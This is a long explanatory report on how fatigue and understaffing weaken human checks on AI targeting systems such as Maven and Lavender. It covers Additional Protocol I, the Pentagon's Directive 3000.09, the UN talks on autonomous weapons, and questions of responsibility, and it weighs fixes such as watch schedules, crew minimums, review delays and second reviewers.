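It isn't known who the officials were or what made them look again. They had time to do so because aircraft have to fly out and a boarding party has to get ready before an interception, and they could call it off until the last moment. If the chatbot had mislabelled a building on a list of first-day missile targets, they might not have had time to notice the error.

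## What do law and policy require for operators under strain?

The law of war sets no minimum hours of sleep or staffing levels for people who approve attacks. Its rules on weapons and attacks are general, and lawyers disagree about how far they cover the condition of operators.

The two most relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Ukraine and Russia are parties to it. The United States, Israel and Iran are not, although the United States accepts a duty to take feasible precautions in attacks and, under its own policy, reviews new weapons. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that existing law also covers autonomous weapons, even though states have not agreed on special rules for them.

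### Article 36: reviewing a new weapon

Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the protocol limits this review to normal or expected use, although the treaty's wording sounds broad enough to include use by an exhausted crew. A state need not foresee every misuse, because people can misuse almost any weapon.

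The review therefore covers a depleted crew only if such a crew is expected. If software proposes a wrong target five times in 100, a rested crew that catches 80 per cent of the errors lets through one wrong target per 100 proposals, and a tired crew that catches 40 per cent lets through three. A lawyer who sees only the rested crew's figure might approve a system that she would have rejected on the tired crew's figure.

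If a system is acceptable only because an attentive person catches its mistakes, the better reading of Article 36 seems to be that reviewers must consider how attentive that person is likely to be. One objection is that every weapon is more dangerous in tired hands, and nobody reviews a rifle for each possible state of the soldier holding it. But a rifle doesn't choose targets that its user must then correct. The military's own records can help reviewers judge what conditions to expect. When a navy's ships have sailed well short of their required crews for years, it is hard for reviewers to treat a short-handed crew as unexpected. Few states publish their reviews, so it is difficult to tell whether any of them apply this reading.

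Militaries carry out legal reviews during procurement, when they also specify how people and machines will interact, according to a briefing listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. A reviewer could therefore approve a system on conditions, such as a minimum crew or a limit on the number of proposals the system makes per hour.

In September 2026 Hegseth directed that US legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. A lawyer can read a crewing plan in that time, but a trial with a sleep-deprived crew would have to take place before the review period began. The memo comes closer than most policy to addressing staffing. It counts the delivery of a system as a success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely, which requires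 the right personnel and training. But a unit could meet that test when the equipment arrives and lose half its trained people a month later.

### Article 57: precautions in an attack

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on each attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. Many states define "feasible" as practically possible given the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations.

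On a narrow reading, a commander whose only reviewers are exhausted is required to do only what they can manage. The legal standard would then fall as the crew's condition worsened, even if the commander had caused the exhaustion. On a wider reading, her earlier decisions also count, because Article 57 requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations. She could not then choose an impossible pace and use the lack of time as an excuse.

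*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes between time shortages that the situation imposes and those that superiors create. For example, a nuclear attack leaves little time because a missile usually takes less than 30 minutes to arrive. AI that detects the launch sooner may not give leaders more time to think, because somebody has to check whether the warning is real. Superiors create a shortage when they expect people to keep up with the machine, as officers in Gaza reportedly did.

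The targeting cell's nine tired reviewers could properly check only 45 of 60 proposals an hour, and how they should handle the other 15 depends largely on the targets. If these are rocket launchers about to fire on a city, a quick look may be all that is feasible. If they are supply depots that will still be there tomorrow, waiting does little harm and a rushed approval is much harder to defend.

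The wider reading has some support from past practice. In 2000 a committee reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal. It wrote that a commander "must set up an effective intelligence gathering system" to collect and evaluate information on potential targets. This is a duty to organise the work before any particular attack, and a system without enough alert people to run it is hardly effective. However, the committee said commanders need some discretion over how they use their resources.

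Amoroso and colleagues conclude that the reported practice in Gaza broke the rule on precautions. They also argue that accepting a system with a 10 per cent error rate means accepting the virtual certainty of attacking people whom the law protects. The first conclusion is reasonable if +972's sources are right, but the Israeli military disputes their account. An error rate alone does not establish the second, since every method of finding targets produces some errors. A lawyer would also need to know which errors a feasible check would have caught.

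### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

American policy gives more detail about operators. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the Department of Defense revised it in January 2023. FAS, an American science policy group, quoted the 2012 version's list of possible causes of failure, which began with human error and problems in human-machine interaction. The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, relies mainly on design, testing and training to prevent such failures.

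| Subject | Requirement | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Will operators have the time and alertness to use it? |
| Testing | Systems must work in "realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries" | Will the test crew be tired or short-handed? |
| Training | Operators and commanders must understand what the system can and cannot do | Can a depleted unit spare people for refresher courses? |
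| Interface | Displays and controls must be "readily understandable to trained operators" | Will operators still understand them after a night awake? |

As with the department's engineering rules, whoever plans the trial can choose a rested crew. The directive also sets no shift limits or minimum crew size. The word "appropriate" is deliberately loose. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government called it a flexible term and explained that the right level of judgement varies with the weapon and the situation.

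People who operate or authorise these weapons must also use "appropriate care". A commander could read this as a reason to replace a sleepless operator. But the department's instruction on sleep allows exceptions for the mission and does not make rest a condition for approving a strike.

The directive normally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. It waives this requirement for operator-supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks by targeting objects such as missiles. The waiver appears to cover Aegis and probably many uses of Patriot, which are among the weapons with the longest record of mistakes under pressure. There are good reasons for the waiver, including the military's long experience with these systems, and they must still meet the directive's other requirements. But the waiver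 removes a point at which a senior official could ask about crews.

#### A revision under way

In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline, 3 September, passed with no public sign of a new version. The memorandum also calls for a training curriculum on the abilities and limits of AI. It defines a robust system as one that performs well in varied circumstances, including outside its intended operating conditions, but has no equivalent standard for the crew.

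Senator Ruben Gallego worries that a hurried revision could make matters worse. In a letter to Hegseth a week after the order, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement.

Other American policies this year have mostly aimed at speed. On 9 January, as part of the department's new AI strategy, Hegseth ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The order removes limits that a company might set, but does nothing about how many people use its models or how much rest they get. In April the military revised its targeting doctrine. The new text anticipates a shift from people starting actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring",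 according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report. The doctrine also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

If the doctrine takes effect as written, more operators will have to watch for rare mistakes, the job that tired people do worst. Requiring that operators be able to intervene would not ensure that they notice when they should.

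### The gap for decision support

Maven, the Gospel and Lavender recommend targets to people, so they generally fall outside rules written for autonomous weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, say that Directive 3000.09 doesn't extend to such tools. The boundary is slightly less clear, because the directive covers semi-autonomous weapons, including functions that point out possible targets to an operator. A separate program that analyses intelligence at a headquarters falls outside the directive, even if its output leads to the same strike.

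The GGE on LAWS, the group of government experts that conducts the UN talks, drew a similar boundary in its draft *Rolling text* (2025), which described an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Lavender falls outside that description when a person spends 20 seconds approving each target, however little she checks.

Article 57 still applies, because it binds the people who plan and decide on attacks whatever software they use. Article 36 is less certain to apply, because it requires states to review a new "means or method of warfare", and lawyers can argue over whether software that only advises is one. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would make such reviews mandatory. They would also require operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage, and commanders to name one accountable person for each engagement. These proposals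 are sensible for rested, fully staffed units, but operators in a depleted unit could respond to an order to review carefully by simply filling in more forms to say they had.

### The UN negotiations

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that decide by consensus. The draft circulated in the summer of 2026 included several protections that could help an operator. In a working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) supported a paragraph requiring human judgement and control, with specific measures to put this into practice. It also supported a requirement that the weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. A tired operator has a better chance of supervising a weapon that behaves predictably.

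The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* says American and Russian diplomats had first removed the words "predictable" and "reliable", along with a requirement for a person to check certain AI-identified targets before a strike. The article relays a Washington Post report based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. The deleted requirement would not, by itself, have required that person to be fit to do the check.

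In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate said that references to control and judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct control of a weapon. On this view, a state could meet the requirement for control and judgement partly through decisions made before the operator's shift began.

The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a compromise. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that states gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible.

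About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal treaty negotiations but could not get consensus. Russia's procedural objections had also led to some formal sessions being cancelled, diplomats said in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). In a General Assembly committee a month earlier, 163 states had backed a call to negotiate an instrument. In Geneva, however, one state can block an agreement, and some observers think supporters should prepare to negotiate elsewhere.

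The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. It wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and to restrict the rest. It has also proposed limiting the permitted weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. This would help a strained crew more than another approval step would, because the crew would have fewer difficult judgements to make. A school wrongly recorded as a military base could still be in danger, but the weapon could not lawfully attack buildings because of how they were thought to be used.

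### What is meaningful human control?

Campaigners and many states want the law to require "meaningful human control". The phrase appeals to them because it rules out approvals given without time or understanding. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, argues that nobody can be properly accountable without such control, and that users need a working understanding of the system to have it. A well-rested operator who missed the training on a recent software update may not meet that standard.

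Critics object that "meaningful" is too vague to apply. Courts apply vague standards, such as what a reasonable commander would have done, but usually after the fact. A commander at 3 a.m. needs to know whether her crew's checks are still meaningful before she sends the next target. Neither the campaigners nor the drafters have agreed on a threshold, in minutes or hours, that she could use.

The legal scholar Lena Trabucco objects instead that the usual idea of meaningful control is too narrow. She thinks software designers, commanders and operators exercise judgement at many points in a weapon's life. In her account, operators guide and watch a deployed weapon and can stop it. They also authorise updates and supervise any learning by the system. She accepts that machine speed, automation bias and the difficulty of staying vigilant limit what operators can do.

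Spreading control across a weapon's life fits the evidence on strain well, since the people who decide an operator's workload often do so years before she starts work. But if many people share control, each may leave the checking to somebody else or to the software, as some staff did before the Minab strike. The approach works only if each person knows which checks are hers and can still carry them out when the unit is understaffed.

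### Who is responsible for a wrong approval?

One argument for blaming the operator is that she can refuse, and may be the last person able to stop the attack. Another is that if exhaustion excused every mistake, soldiers could plead it after almost any battle. She can also be at fault for something within her control, such as skipping a check she had time to make.

But she doesn't write the roster, and tired people are poor judges of how impaired they are. Her incentives may also favor deferring to the AI. Amoroso and colleagues note that an operator may expect personal blame if she overrides the system and is wrong, but can blame the AI if she accepts a bad recommendation. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because, like the part of a car built to absorb a crash, the operator takes the blame for a failure in a system she had little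 control over.

Criminal law only partly addresses mistakes made under strain. Attacking civilians is a war crime when it is intentional, so an exhausted operator who honestly believes that a hospital is an enemy headquarters will usually not be guilty. After the Kunduz strike, the US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges because it judged the errors unintentional. The operator's commander may also escape criminal liability. Command responsibility makes commanders liable for crimes by their subordinates that they should have prevented, and an honest mistake is generally not a crime.

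A commander can still be responsible for her own decisions, and she often knows more about the overall risk than the operator does. Suppose 10 per cent of a system's proposals are wrong and a rushed check catches none of them. The operator faces a 10 per cent chance of error on each target. If errors are independent, a commander who orders 100 such attacks has about a 1 in 38,000 chance (0.9 to the power of 100) of making no mistake. She can be practically certain that some attacks will hit the wrong target, even though she does not know which. Lawyers disagree about whether such knowledge amounts to criminal intent, but it is at least a strong reason to hold her responsible for failing to slow down.

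Investigators may still hold only the person who gave the order responsible, as they largely did with the captain of the Gettysburg. That can be fair when he ignored a warning he could have acted on, but is less fair when his superiors had left him with an untrained crew and faulty equipment. A commander in Ukraine may have lost half her operators to enemy attacks through no fault of her own side, but she usually still has some choice about how many attacks to make with those who remain.

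The state is least able to shift responsibility to others. Under Additional Protocol I, it is responsible for all acts of its armed forces, regardless of which officer or ministry caused a staff shortage. This can give victims a claim to compensation without proof that a tired individual committed a crime, although they often have no court to hear it.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways' proposal to name an accountable person could help if that person sets the pace and can stop the work. If the person named is whoever is on shift, the proposal would make it official that the operator takes the blame for failures she had little control over. Either way, investigators need to know how long the operator had been awake, how many colleagues were present and how many of the AI's proposals were waiting for review. Without those records, it is hard for the operator to prove that she was exhausted, or for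 her commander to prove that she had enough rest and time.

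## Should militaries automate more, or give operators better conditions?

Records of sleep and staffing would help investigators decide who was to blame for a wrong approval, but they come too late to prevent it. To prevent wrong approvals, a military could give operators more rest, more colleagues or fewer targets to review. It could also automate the decision, since software does not get tired.

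### The case for more automation

Michael Santoro, a management professor at Santa Clara University, argues in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that human override works worst in the situations where people trust it most. In battle, the person who has to overrule the machine has little time and incomplete information, and may be frightened or exhausted.

Santoro disputes the usual view that only a person can judge whether a vehicle's timing and movements look suspicious. His example is a white van that intelligence has loosely linked to a threat. He argues that if those cues are regular enough to guide a person, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If the person is relying on intuition instead, stress and fatigue may have distorted it. He responds similarly to the objection that every battle is different, arguing that a situation too unusual for a model trained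 on extensive data will probably be too unusual for one hurried person as well.

Any rule for vans also has to balance two errors, attacking a harmless van and letting a dangerous one go. Santoro thinks leaders should set that balance in advance. Otherwise each operator sets her own, and it may shift as she tires. He would still want people to set the system's limits during design. In combat, they would watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong, but would no longer be the main safeguard on each attack.

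Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, agrees that having a person oversee a machine can create a false sense of security. Her best example is the catapult launch from an aircraft carrier. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during the launch, though they still watch closely and remain responsible, because the flight computer sets the right angle and a pilot who tries to help makes a crash more likely.

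Catapult launches suit automation unusually well because the computer can measure nearly everything it needs, the physics hardly changes, and the result is clear within seconds. Feedback on target selection can take much longer, and the person who chose a building as a target may not learn for months that it was a school.

### Is a tired check worse than none?

Santoro has to show more than that tired people make mistakes. An operator's veto is useful as long as she rejects a larger share of wrong proposals than of right ones. If she rejects 20 per cent of both, her vetoes are no better than random, and removing her would not make the attacks less accurate.

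The sonar operators who had been awake for 24 hours did much better than that. They rejected 77 per cent of the software's wrong cues and 19 per cent of its correct ones. Suppose a reviewer performed equally well on 100 proposed targets, ten of them wrong. About two wrong attacks would go ahead instead of ten, but the reviewer would also reject about 17 genuine targets. On these figures a tired specialist is still a valuable check, though leaders could reasonably disagree about whether the trade is a good one, which supports Santoro's point about settling the balance in advance.

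The sonar operators could work without hurry or interruption, but a reviewer with 20 seconds and only the machine's own summary to look at may reject almost at random. Santoro is probably right about her. That doesn't mean the military should remove her, because it could instead give her more time and better evidence.

### What automation leaves for people

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the classic objection to automating more in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the operator with the rest, including failures they did not foresee. The operator gets little practice at the ordinary work but needs more skill than before when something unusual happens. Otherwise the job is to watch the system, which people do badly even when rested. Hawley criticized the Army's automation of Patriot on the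 same grounds.

Santoro's monitors could take a long time to detect some faults. Suppose a system normally attacks one wrong target in 100, and a fault raises this to five in 100. The faulty system would make one mistake in its first 20 attacks on average, but a working system would make at least one about 18 per cent of the time, so one mistake is weak evidence of a fault. Three mistakes in 60 attacks would be convincing, because a working system would make at least three only about 2 per cent of the time. By then, however, three attacks would have hit the wrong target, and the monitor would need to have learned of all three. She might notice some faults sooner, for example if the system suddenly proposed twice as many targets, but plausible mistakes could continue undetected for a long time.

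Machines can also fail in unfamiliar places. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, American staff used Maven to follow refugees at the start of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but its image recognition was of little use until engineers added satellite images of Ukraine. They had trained it on data from earlier American operations, mainly in Afghanistan. A model used in unfamiliar conditions may give wrong answers with high confidence, and its operator may not notice.

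A tired operator who has only the same data as the machine will often do no better than it. But people can sometimes get evidence that the machine lacks, for example by asking troops on the ground or answering a call from a hospital. The analyst who noticed changes at the Minab site had found information that the main target database did not contain. Much of the disagreement about human override is therefore about whether the operator has a separate source of information and time to use it. Automation can also repeat a mistake more widely, because a faulty model can misjudge the same kind of van everywhere until engineers fix it, while a tired operator may misjudge one.

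Someone also has to choose the machine's settings. After a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado in 2003, the Army told crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that a person would have to act before a missile could be fired. In the second fatal Patriot shootdown, a tactical director ordered the launchers to ready status only as a preparation, and the system fired automatically. According to Hawley's account, which Americans for Responsible Innovation cite, the director either did not know this would happen or forgot, so he did not realise that his order amounted to a decision to fire.

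Santoro could answer that rested people can make many such decisions in advance and have others check them. This is the best reason for moving judgement earlier, and it applies to the rules for opening fire and the choice of training data. It applies less to settings that crews change in battle or databases that staff update every day.

| Task | Sensible division of work | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepting a rocket or shell in flight | Machine, within limits people have set | There is no time for a person to approve each shot |
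| Comparing coordinates with a no-strike list | Machine, with a person who must answer every match | The comparison is exact and repetitive |
| Searching long videos for vehicles | Machine first, then a person | People's attention fades, but the model may fail in new terrain |
| Deciding whether a building is a military target | Person, with time and separate evidence | The decisive fact may be missing from the machine's data |
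| Choosing how many errors to accept | Senior officials, in advance | This is a judgement about values and law |

Autonomy could also keep Ukrainian operators away from Russian drones, which extra sleep can't do. But an army that automates everything it sensibly can will still need people for the last two rows and to maintain the machines.

### Watch schedules, naps and light

A schedule that follows the body clock should help sailors sleep when their bodies are ready to. The body needs at least a week to adjust to night work, so a sailor whose watch hours keep changing never adjusts. *Work and Rest Patterns and Psychomotor Vigilance Performance of Crewmembers* (Shattuck and Matsangas, 2014) compared 41 sailors aboard the destroyer USS Jason Dunham who had three hours on watch and nine off with 11 who had six on and six off.

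The sailors on the three-and-nine schedule slept 6.46 hours a day, compared with 5.89 for the others, and more of their sleep came at night. Their reaction-test performance varied less on 11 of 13 measures. Their average scores were also better, but that difference could have been due to chance.

Both schedules repeat at the same times every day, so the body clock can explain only part of the result. The three-and-nine schedule also divides each post among four people instead of two, so each person is on watch for six hours a day instead of 12. Much of the benefit may come from having twice as many people, and a captain with only half the trained sailors the schedule needs can't adopt it.

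*The Sleep Regularity Index* (Guzzetti, Matsangas and colleagues, 2025) offers a fairer comparison, using records from 218 sailors on four ships in 2017. Some worked the three-and-nine schedule. Others worked five hours on and 15 off, which also takes four people and averages six hours of watch a day, but each watch starts four hours earlier in the day than the last. The index measures how often a person is in the same state, asleep or awake, at the same time on consecutive days. It runs from −100 to 100, where 100 means the person sleeps and wakes at the same times every day.

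The median index score was 72 on the fixed schedule and 43 on the moving one. By the index's formula, a typical sailor was asleep at times they had been awake the day before, or the reverse, for about 3.4 hours a day on the fixed schedule and 6.8 hours on the moving one. Both groups slept for roughly the same time, 6.6 and 6.9 hours. Guzzetti and colleagues did not measure how well the sailors worked, though they cite earlier research in which irregular sleep harmed performance.

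Better field evidence is hard to get. *Sleep in the United States Military*, a review, explains that researchers can't routinely interrupt a mission to collect data and that military schedules change too often for clean comparisons.

Fixed schedules cost little if a ship has enough people, and the Naval Postgraduate School reports that dozens of ships have asked its researchers for help with them. Captains can adapt the schedules to the posts they have. But other duties can still cut into the time scheduled for sleep, and GAO expects sailors to keep struggling to get enough sleep until the Navy deals with its crew shortages.

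Naps cost even less. Military Times' *These Navy ships have the most sailor burnout, study finds* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 16,000 sailors. Those who napped more often had lower odds of high job stress and of trouble functioning, but a lighter workload could explain both the napping and the better outcomes, since sailors with less work have more chances to nap. Those who napped at least five days a week were more likely to report many days of poor mental health, perhaps because they were already exhausted. Anne Germain, a co-author who runs an insomnia-care company, describes naps as a stopgap that may help a sailor get through the next six or 12 hours. Sailors slept an average of 5.4 hours a day and reported needing 7.7, a large gap for naps to fill.

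Researchers are also trying to shift sailors' body clocks with timed lighting. Military Times' *‘Light recipes’ tested to combat sailor fatigue at sea* (2026) describes a trial on a destroyer. Each sailor wears an arm patch that records sleep, and controllers change the brightness and colour of the light. The researchers are taking saliva samples to see whether melatonin, a hormone that follows the body clock, shifts as intended. Eliza Van Reen, who leads the work, also owns the company behind the lights. The trial had no published results as of January 2026.

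### Predicting and monitoring fatigue

Software can estimate how tired a crew will be before it starts work. The Fatigue Avoidance Scheduling Tool uses a person's sleep and the time of day to predict how much her performance will fall. Shattuck and Matsangas mention a Canadian study that used this kind of modelling to compare four naval watch schedules. The schedule of six hours on, six hours off, which Canadian submarines used, came out worst.

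The best-known check on the tool comes from American railways. In 2006 Steven Hursh, who developed the model behind it, and his colleagues examined crews' work histories before 400 accidents involving human error and 1,000 with other causes. Human-error accidents were more likely when the model predicted poor performance, and about 65 per cent more likely than chance at the lowest scores. The other accidents showed no such pattern. This is good evidence that the model can distinguish risky schedules from safer ones across many crews, but it can't predict whether a particular operator will fail to catch a particular wrong target, and it leaves out fear and workload.

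Wearable sensors can let militaries measure operators' sleep instead of making assumptions about it. DVIDS's *NHRC Showcases CREW Fatigue Risk Monitoring System at Pentagon Lab Day* describes a Navy system that collects sleep data from smart rings, works without an internet connection and identifies sailors at risk in near real time. The Naval Health Research Center's *From Fatigue to Bio-Threats* explains that companion software uses the data to write watch schedules, so leaders can assign duties according to rest as well as availability. About 200 sailors on the destroyer USS Curtis Wilbur wore rings and watches during a 2024 exercise. These accounts come from the system's developers and don't report whether it reduced errors.

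A warning helps only if somebody can act on it. If the system flagged everyone who slept less than six hours, it would probably flag most of a crew that averages 5.4 hours. The captain could still use the data to choose the least tired person for the most dangerous watch, but someone else would then have to do that person's work. Sailors may also resist wearing a device if they think commanders will use the data against them. The developers let sailors see their own data, which they say makes sailors more willing to take part.

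The Navy began pilot programmes for sleep monitoring and watch planning in 2020. GAO reports that officials found them promising but lacked dedicated money to expand them. By September 2025, the Navy had extended its crew rest policy to aircraft carriers. Cordle (2026), in *Towards a Fatigue Management System for the U.S. Navy*, argues that the Navy still lacks an overarching programme, and that people too tired to be allowed to fly may still drive a ship.

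### Stimulants

Drugs counter fatigue faster than any new work schedule. Caffeine restored some of the SEAL trainees' vigilance, though not their marksmanship. The US Air Force has long let some pilots take dextroamphetamine on long missions, and it later approved modafinil, which doctors prescribe for narcolepsy. Both of these prescription drugs can keep a sleep-deprived person awake and responsive for hours.

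Drugs that keep operators awake may not restore the judgement needed to check a machine. In 1997 Joseph Baranski and Ross Pigeau, at a Canadian defence laboratory, reported an experiment in which 41 military volunteers went 64 hours without sleep and took modafinil, dextroamphetamine or a placebo. Those on modafinil became overconfident in their answers, especially two to four hours after a dose. An overconfident reviewer who feels alert may be harder to correct than one who knows she is tired.

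In April 2002, an American F-16 pilot in Afghanistan killed four Canadian soldiers when he bombed their training exercise. His lawyers blamed the amphetamines supplied by the Air Force, which rejected the claim. This case alone can't settle whether the drugs were to blame, because he was also flying at night and believed he was under fire. Stimulants postpone the need for sleep and can make the next sleep worse, so they are better suited to getting a crew home than to keeping a targeting cell running for months.

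### Minimum crews and limits on the machine

American nuclear plants must have a minimum number of licensed operators on each shift, and the regulator normally limits people in key safety jobs to 72 hours of work in seven days. By comparison, sailors on the USS Jason Dunham who stood watch for six hours on and six hours off were on duty for about 105 hours a week.

A targeting cell could have a similar minimum, with software functions that switch off as the number of fit reviewers falls. With 12, the cell might handle every kind of target. With nine, the software might stop proposing buildings, and with six it might propose only weapons that were firing at friendly troops. The rule would have to count only people who were trained and rested. If it counted everyone on the roster, a commander could meet the minimum by assigning untrained or exhausted people.

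The evidence for switching off functions when a crew falls below a minimum size is mostly analogy with civilian industries. The Navy has set crewing targets based on risk and reviews them every year, according to GAO, but its ships still sail short-handed. The rule would do the most harm in a long war, when units that had lost people would lose functions too. An enemy who knew the threshold would have another reason to attack operators. Switching off defences against incoming missiles could also kill the crew, so minimums suit planned attacks better than self-defence. The Patriot crew's mistake with its launchers shows that crews would need practice at turning functions back on.

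Filling the posts would avoid most of these problems, but it would take a long time. If the Navy plans for the crews its ships require instead of the posts it has funded, it needs 3,000 to 10,000 more people over the next 30 years.

A less drastic rule would limit how many proposals the machine can send:

proposals per hour = reviewers × 60 × target utilisation ÷ minutes per review

Twelve reviewers who take ten minutes per proposal can handle 60 proposals an hour if they spend 83 per cent of their time reviewing. If only nine are present and fatigue lengthens each review to 12 minutes, the limit falls to 37. The software would then hold back 23 proposals an hour, and the screen should display that number because commanders may otherwise assume that nothing is waiting.

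Air traffic managers do something similar when they slow or divert flights because a control centre is short of staff. Passengers are late, but each controller still has a manageable number of aircraft. In war, delay can be more dangerous, because one of the 23 proposals might be to strike a launcher that is about to fire. The software could rank proposals by urgency, but its ranking would then determine which of its mistakes the reviewers never see. Checking a few low-ranked proposals at random would help them catch errors in the ranking.

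### A minimum of five seconds

Americans for Responsible Innovation want Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation and a lethal attack. Commanders could waive the delay for a necessary mission if they notified Congress. The law would exempt defences that have to react faster, such as those that shoot down rockets and shells.

The figure comes partly from research on drivers who take back control from an automated car. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* puts the minimum for basic awareness at about three seconds, with large gains up to about seven. For an upper limit, it cites research in which position data about ten seconds old made friendly forces harder to identify. But that study concerned old data, and an operator who takes ten seconds to think can still be looking at fresh data.

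The driving study, by Zhenji Lu and two colleagues, also gives weaker support for five seconds than the proposal suggests. They showed 34 people clips of traffic lasting between one and 20 seconds and asked them to place the cars on a plan of the road. Accuracy about the cars' positions levelled off between seven and 12 seconds, but judgements of their speed were still improving at 20. An operator deciding whether a building is a barracks or a school has a harder job, because the people in the study already knew they were looking at cars.

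The group proposes five seconds as a minimum and admits that this might not have prevented the Tornado shootdown, in which it says the operator had less than ten seconds. The British inquiry put the time at about a minute. If the inquiry is right, the crew had many times the proposed minimum and still fired. The 20-second checks that one officer described in Gaza would also have met the minimum.

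The rule's waiver requirement might matter more than its delay. At present, a weapon can attack at machine speed unless something forbids it. Under the proposal, somebody would have to request a waiver and explain why no person could review the attack. The main drawback is that an enemy without the delay could fire first. Another risk is that five seconds becomes the normal review time. A longer minimum would do little harm in planned attacks on buildings, since buildings don't move, but reviewers who are behind could still wait for the button to activate instead of using the time to review the attack.

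### A second reviewer

A second reviewer helps if she makes different mistakes from the first. If each catches 60 per cent of wrong proposals and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 84 per cent. If both rely on the same old satellite image, the second may catch almost nothing that the first missed.

In a study published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues had people perform a simulated flight task alone or in pairs. Pairs were as likely as individuals to follow wrong automated advice, but training that warned participants about automation bias reduced these errors.

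The second reviewer would therefore do better to work from another source, without seeing the first reviewer's answer or the machine's confidence score. Fully checking everyone's work a second time also doubles the staff required, so a cell that needs 12 people for single reviews would need 24. A depleted unit that tries it with 12 will halve its output or rush both reviews. It makes more sense to reserve the second check for attacks that could kill many civilians, plus a few others chosen at random.

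### Automation that adapts to workload

Instead of adding people, a system could give its operator more or less to do as conditions change. In 1996 Parasuraman and two colleagues tested this with another engine-monitoring task. Some people took over the monitoring from the automation for ten minutes. After the automation resumed, they caught significantly more of its failures than people who had never taken over.

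An overloaded operator needs an easier task. In 2007, Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell of the US Air Force Research Laboratory reported on a simulated drone task. Software estimated each operator's mental load from signals such as brain activity, and made the task easier when the load was high. Performance improved more than when the same help came at random times, and most when the researchers had set the threshold for each person.

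A military system could combine the two, handing work back to operators in quiet hours and taking it over when they are busy. The experiments are encouraging, but they were short and nobody was trying to deceive the system. In adaptive systems such as Conklin and colleagues' submarine design, the machine also makes the most decisions by itself when its operator is least able to check them. That is acceptable for sorting maintenance alerts, but for approving targets it would be safer to slow the machine down.

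### A test that would expose the problem

Kahn points out that militaries have unusual control over the people who use their systems, through training, rules and testing. They could use that control to measure how much worse depleted crews are at checking the machine's proposals. The same crews would review matching sets of proposals under four conditions, with a few errors planted among them. The results below are invented.

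| Planted errors caught | Full crew | A third of the crew missing |
|---|---|---|
| Rested | 80% | 65% |
| After two weeks of short sleep | 70% | 40% |

In this example, fatigue alone lowers the figure by ten percentage points and understaffing alone by 15. With both, the figure is 40 per cent, rather than the 55 per cent it would be if the two effects simply added up. A military that tested fatigue and understaffing separately would miss this extra drop.

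The tired condition should last for weeks, with crews sleeping the five or six hours a night that sailors report, because a single sleepless night is a different strain. Half the crews should go through this condition first and half last, with time to recover in between, so that practice doesn't hide the effect of fatigue, as it may have done in the sonar experiment. The planted errors should include several kinds, such as an outdated label, a vehicle that changes direction and a target that matches a no-strike list. They should also be as rare as the designers expect real errors to be, because people miss more of what they seldom see.

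The testers would need to record more than the errors caught:

- How many correct proposals the crew rejects. Otherwise a crew that refused everything would get a perfect score.
- What evidence each reviewer opens, for how long, and which steps she drops as the queue grows.
- How confident she is in each answer.
- How well the crew copes when the testers switch the software off without warning.

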